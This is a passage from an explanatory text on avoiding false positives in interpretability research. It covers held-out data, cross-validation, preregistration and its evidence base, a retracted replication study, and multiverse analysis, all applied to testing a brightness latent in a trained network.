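3. otherwise returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a budget;
4. stops answering once the budget is used up.

The analyst therefore learns very little about the held-out examples unless a result fails to carry over to them. With a threshold of 0.04, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the simulation. But the theorem requires about a million held-out examples to guarantee ten answers to within 0.1 with 95% confidence and a budget of one. The simulation used 10,000, with settings looser than the proof allows.

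Another idea in the same paper suits small samples better. Suppose a colleague keeps the held-out images and tells the researcher only whether each test passed. After $b$ answers there are at most $2^b$ possible sequences of answers, so the false-positive rate of the next test is at most $2^b$ times its nominal rate. If the researcher stops at the first pass, every further test must follow an unbroken run of failures, and a Bonferroni correction for the maximum number of tests is enough. A researcher who allows four attempts would then need $p<0.0125$ in each to keep the overall false-positive rate at 0.05.

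### Cross-validation and new training runs

*Cross-validation* lets the researcher use every example for both selection and testing. The researcher could divide the twenty images into five groups of four, hold out each group in turn, and search for the best latent on the other sixteen. *Nested cross-validation* adds an inner loop for further choices, such as how strongly to shrink a probe's weights. The researcher makes those choices by cross-validating within the sixteen images, then tests the outcome on the remaining four.

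A correlation over four images is nearly worthless, so it is better to compute one $R^2$ from the predictions for all twenty held-out images. This $R^2$ describes the search procedure rather than latent 7, because each of the five searches may pick a different latent. The searches also share most of their images, so the usual p-value does not apply. The researcher can get a valid p-value by shuffling the labels and rerunning everything, including both loops. Cross-validation doesn't make it safe to reuse data. Dwork and colleagues note that their analyst would still have overfitted if they had used cross-validation to check the attributes, because they would have used the same data to choose the attributes and to test the final classifier.

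A claim that a training method produces a brightness latent has to be tested on new training runs. The researcher settles the training settings and the rule for finding the latent on some runs, then applies them to runs with new seeds. A rule is necessary because a latent's index in one run doesn't identify the corresponding latent in another. In each new run, the researcher uses one set of images to select the latent and another to test it. Several checkpoints of one run still count as one run. If five out of five new runs pass, the researcher can be 95% confident only that more than about 55% of all runs would. Raising that figure above 90% would take 29 passes out of 29.

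### What new examples cannot settle

Held-out images usually come from the same source as the original images. If brightness and contrast are closely correlated in that source, a latent that tracks contrast will pass a test for brightness on the held-out images too. A latent in an untrained network can also pass, so a good held-out score doesn't show that training produced the match.

### Writing the plan down

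Readers can't see how often a researcher looked at the held-out data or when they chose the score. *Preregistration* gives readers a record. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues) defines it as committing to the steps of an analysis without knowing the outcomes, usually by posting the plan on an independent registry.

A plan has to leave nothing to decide later. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, require it to be specific (every phase in detail), precise (open to only one interpretation) and exhaustive (explicitly ruling out anything else). A plan for the brightness latent might look like this:

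| Item | Too loose | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | the trained model | the final checkpoint of one named run |
| Latent | a brightness latent | latent 7, with the same sign as in the first twenty images |
| Labels | human ratings | the average of two people's ratings from 1 to 10 |
| Score | correlation | Pearson correlation, one value per image |
| Images | new images | 29 images, each of a different scene, with no exclusions |
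| Passing | a clear relation | one-sided $p<0.05$ from 9,999 shuffles of the labels |
| History | none given | ten latents and three scores tried on the first twenty images |

Bakker and colleagues compared 53 plans written on a detailed form with 53 written on a form that gave little guidance. They scored each plan on how well it restricted 29 choices that researchers often leave open. A randomly chosen plan from the detailed form would score higher than one from the other form about three times in four, counting ties as half. But neither form removed all the choices, and two people reading the same plan agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained.

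Some problems become apparent only when the researcher looks at the data, for example that latent 7 is zero for most images. Nosek and colleagues suggest registering a decision rule in advance, such as which test to use if the values are not normally distributed. Another option is to scramble the data, here by shuffling the brightness labels. The researcher can then debug the code and look at the spread of every variable without seeing how latent 7 relates to brightness. Nosek and colleagues also accept later changes to a plan if the researcher reports them, because readers can then judge their effect.

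### Two proposals for AI research

Hofman and colleagues propose registering predictive studies in two stages. Before training any model, researchers state the question, the outcome, the data, the metrics and the baselines. They can already have looked at single variables, but not at how the predictors relate to the outcome. After building and tuning a model, but before testing it, they register its details, any changes since the first stage, and whether they have had access to the test data. This would suit interpretability, where researchers often need to explore a network before they know which latent to test.

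The six doctoral students in their trial had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables. Several needed reminders to commit to one choice. All but one saw benefits in the procedure, yet three described responses to a poor test result that involved going back to the test data. Two of those three thought they should be able to keep updating the plan. The trial had no comparison group, so it shows how people use the form but not whether the form makes results more reliable.

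Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that behavioural experiments on language models need preregistration even more than experiments on people do. Another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and a researcher can try different models, prompts and ways of handling refusals without readers of the paper being able to tell. To demonstrate this, Vaccaro tested for anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull an estimate towards it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some versions showed the reverse of anchoring, and others showed an effect larger than the 0.3 to 0.6 typical of people. Real differences between models and questions probably explain part of this range, so it can't be used to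 estimate how often chance produces a false result.

On her proposed form, researchers give the exact model version, the full prompts, and the number of prompts and models they tried beforehand. She also answers several objections. Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration has any benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, and Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes hidden searching easy. Another objection is that anyone can rerun published code. A rerun on new data would expose a fluke, but she points out that the code reproduces only the version the researcher chose to publish. Both replies seem to apply to interpretability, where computing one more correlation on stored activations takes almost no time or money.

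### Does preregistration work?

If preregistration stops researchers from choosing favourable analyses, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) describe three earlier comparisons in psychology that found this, by Schäfer and Schwarz, Scheel and colleagues, and Toth and colleagues. Their own comparison of 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered did not find fewer positive results. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, later found a large difference in parapsychology.

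| Comparison | Type of plan | Positive results with a plan | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz | mixed | 64% | 79% |
| Scheel and colleagues | registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | mixed | 48% | 66% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | registry only | about 68% | about 68% |
| Wiseman and Watt | registry that reviews plans | 16% | 47% |

In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the researchers collect data. This also reduces the pressure to find something, so the first three comparisons don't isolate the effect of writing a plan. van den Akker and colleagues left registered reports out. They found no fewer positive results and no smaller effects, but the preregistered studies typically had larger samples. (Vaccaro cites their study as evidence of smaller effects and more null results, which it did not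 find.)

Wiseman and Watt think that review makes the difference. Their registry, which Watt helped to found, checks each plan and asks for revisions to almost all of them. Researchers cannot withdraw a plan once testing begins. Nobody assigned studies to the registry at random, so more careful researchers may have been more likely to use it. If psychic abilities don't exist, about 5% of sound tests should succeed by chance, so other flaws or missing results may still be inflating the 16%.

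Researchers also depart from their plans. According to Wiseman and Watt, the published main outcome differs from the planned one in about a third of preregistered clinical trials. Some researchers never report back. In *The preregistration halo*, Collins (2024) found that only about half of the trials in an economics registry due to end between 2014 and 2019 were marked "completed".

In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz argues that even perfect plans would leave a problem he calls *pre-hacking*. Results often depend on small details of the design, and journals reward novelty, so researchers can register whichever design they expect to give a new result. An interpretability team could also read the literature, see which disentanglement score favours its type of model, and register that one. An unrelated latent would still pass only 5% of the time on new data, but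 readers would see only the score chosen to favour the model.

### A replication project with an unregistered measure

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues published a study of 16 new findings from four laboratories that had used large samples, preregistration and open methods. Their attempts to replicate the findings succeeded 86% of the time. The Center for Open Science, in its announcement *the reforms are working*, presented the result as showing that these practices go together with high replicability. The center's director, Brian Nosek, co-wrote the paper.

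The team stated in the paper that it had preregistered all its analyses. But Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, found that the plan did not include the measures of replicability. The project originally set out to test for a "decline effect", in which studying an effect makes it shrink. The team found no support for this and put most of those results in the paper's supplement.

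The journal retracted the paper in 2024, citing as one reason the "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Hullman (2024), who reviewed the case for the journal, adds in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that the team sometimes counted the pilot studies as the original discoveries and sometimes the later confirmatory studies, which affected the replication rate they said to expect. In a comment on her post, Andrew Gelman agrees that these are real problems but notes that many papers with them stay in print.

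The retraction concerns the 86% figure, which came from a measure the team chose after it could see the data. That makes the figure weaker evidence than the paper claimed, but it doesn't mean that the replications failed. Collins observes that the episode unintentionally supports preregistration, since a plan that fixed the measure would have constrained the team. The registered plan let critics discover the change, but apparently none of the journal's original reviewers had compared the plan with the paper.

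### Reporting every reasonable definition

A researcher can compute the score under every reasonable definition and report all the results, instead of committing to one definition. This is called a *multiverse analysis*, and a plot of the results in order of size is called a *specification curve*. Vaccaro's 2,430 versions are an example. For the brightness study, this could mean reporting the score under all 64 definitions counted earlier.

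Preregistration limits the false-positive rate of one definition, while a multiverse analysis shows how much the conclusion depends on the definition. The multiverse analysis doesn't provide new evidence, because all 64 scores come from the same images. If latent 7 had the highest correlation in those images by luck, most of the 64 scores will probably be too high. To test the scores together, the researcher can count how many pass and compare that number with the counts from shuffled labels, searching again for the best latent after each shuffle.

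The researcher also has to decide which definitions are reasonable, and can do so after seeing the results. Vaccaro warns that a finding can seem robust because it holds in three models, even though the researcher picked those three from a larger set. There are 84 ways to pick three models from nine. She recommends registering the whole set of versions and the rule for summarising them before running any.

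The plan should summarise scores separately when they measure different things, as a probe's $R^2$ and the MCC do. For a network with evenly mixed latents, averaging the $R^2$ of 1 and the MCC of 0.71 would give 0.86, which describes neither the latents together nor any single latent.
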